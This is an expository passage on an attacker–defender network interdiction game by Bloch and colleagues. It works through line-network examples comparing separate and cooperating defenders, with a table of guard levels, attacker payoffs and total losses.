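In one example, the network is a line from node 0 to node 1 to node 2, where node 1 is worth 0.25 and node 2 is worth 0.80. The attacker chooses node 2 about 88 per cent of the time and gets 0.2428 on average. The paper prints 0.2456, but its equations give 0.2428. Adding a direct link from node 0 to node 2 lowers the attacker's payoff to 0.2420.

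The new link makes the attacker very slightly worse off, even though the attacker could ignore it. Node 2 expects the attacker to use the link, which bypasses node 1, so node 2 guards itself more heavily. The attacker then targets node 1 slightly more often, and node 1 also increases its guard. The attacker would avoid the loss if it could credibly promise not to use the link.

Separate defenders are one obstacle to a duality argument here. The minimax theorem concerns two players with opposed interests, whereas the defenders of nodes 1 and 2 each consider only their own losses. Node 1's guard also protects node 2, but node 1's defender ignores this benefit.

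Bloch and colleagues then let the nodes cooperate, so that a single defender minimises their total losses and guarding costs. Adding the guarding costs to the attacker's payoff makes this game zero-sum, but no cut or flow argument gives its value because the defender's problem is not a linear program. The attacker's chances of getting past successive nodes multiply rather than add, and guarding costs rise with the square of the interception probability.

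Bloch and colleagues solve the cooperative game only on lines, by setting the marginal cost of guarding each node equal to its marginal benefit. If node 1 is one of the attacker's targets, the attacker's payoff is

b(1) × (1 − b(1)).

Every attack must pass node 1, and the attacker is indifferent between its targets, so an attack that gets past node 1 is worth b(1) on average. The defender therefore raises the guard at node 1 until its marginal cost, x(1), equals b(1). If the two nodes are worth 0.5 and 0.8, cooperation lowers the attacker's payoff from 0.40 to 0.25. A smallest cut does not determine this number, because on a line any single node before the last separates node 0 from everything beyond it.

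When the nodes are worth 0.25 and 0.80, the cooperating defender guards both equally, and the attacker always chooses node 2. The table compares this outcome with the others. Total loss includes the cost of guarding.

| Defence and network | Guard at node 1 | Guard at node 2 | Attacker's payoff | Nodes' total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, line | 0.029 | 0.688 | 0.2428 | 0.480 |
| Separate, with the new link | 0.032 | 0.698 | 0.2420 | 0.486 |
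| Cooperating, line | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.2469 | 0.444 |
| Cooperating, with the new link | 0.032 | 0.698 | 0.2420 | 0.486 |

On the line, cooperation slightly helps the attacker, but it also helps the nodes as a group because the defender saves more on guarding than it loses to attacks. Bloch and colleagues prove that cooperation harms the attacker on a line if every node is a target both with and without cooperation, but this example does not meet that condition.

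They also prove that, when the nodes on a line cooperate, a new link from node 0 to a later node never harms the attacker. The proof assumes that node 1 was a target before the change. The example shows that this assumption matters, although they call it inessential, because the new link lowers the attacker's payoff from 0.2469 to 0.2420. The attacker can now reach each node directly, so neither guard protects the other node and cooperation no longer makes a difference. The nodes' total loss still rises, from 0.444 to 0.486, as it must when the attacker in a zero-sum game gains an option. The increase comes entirely from extra spending on guards.
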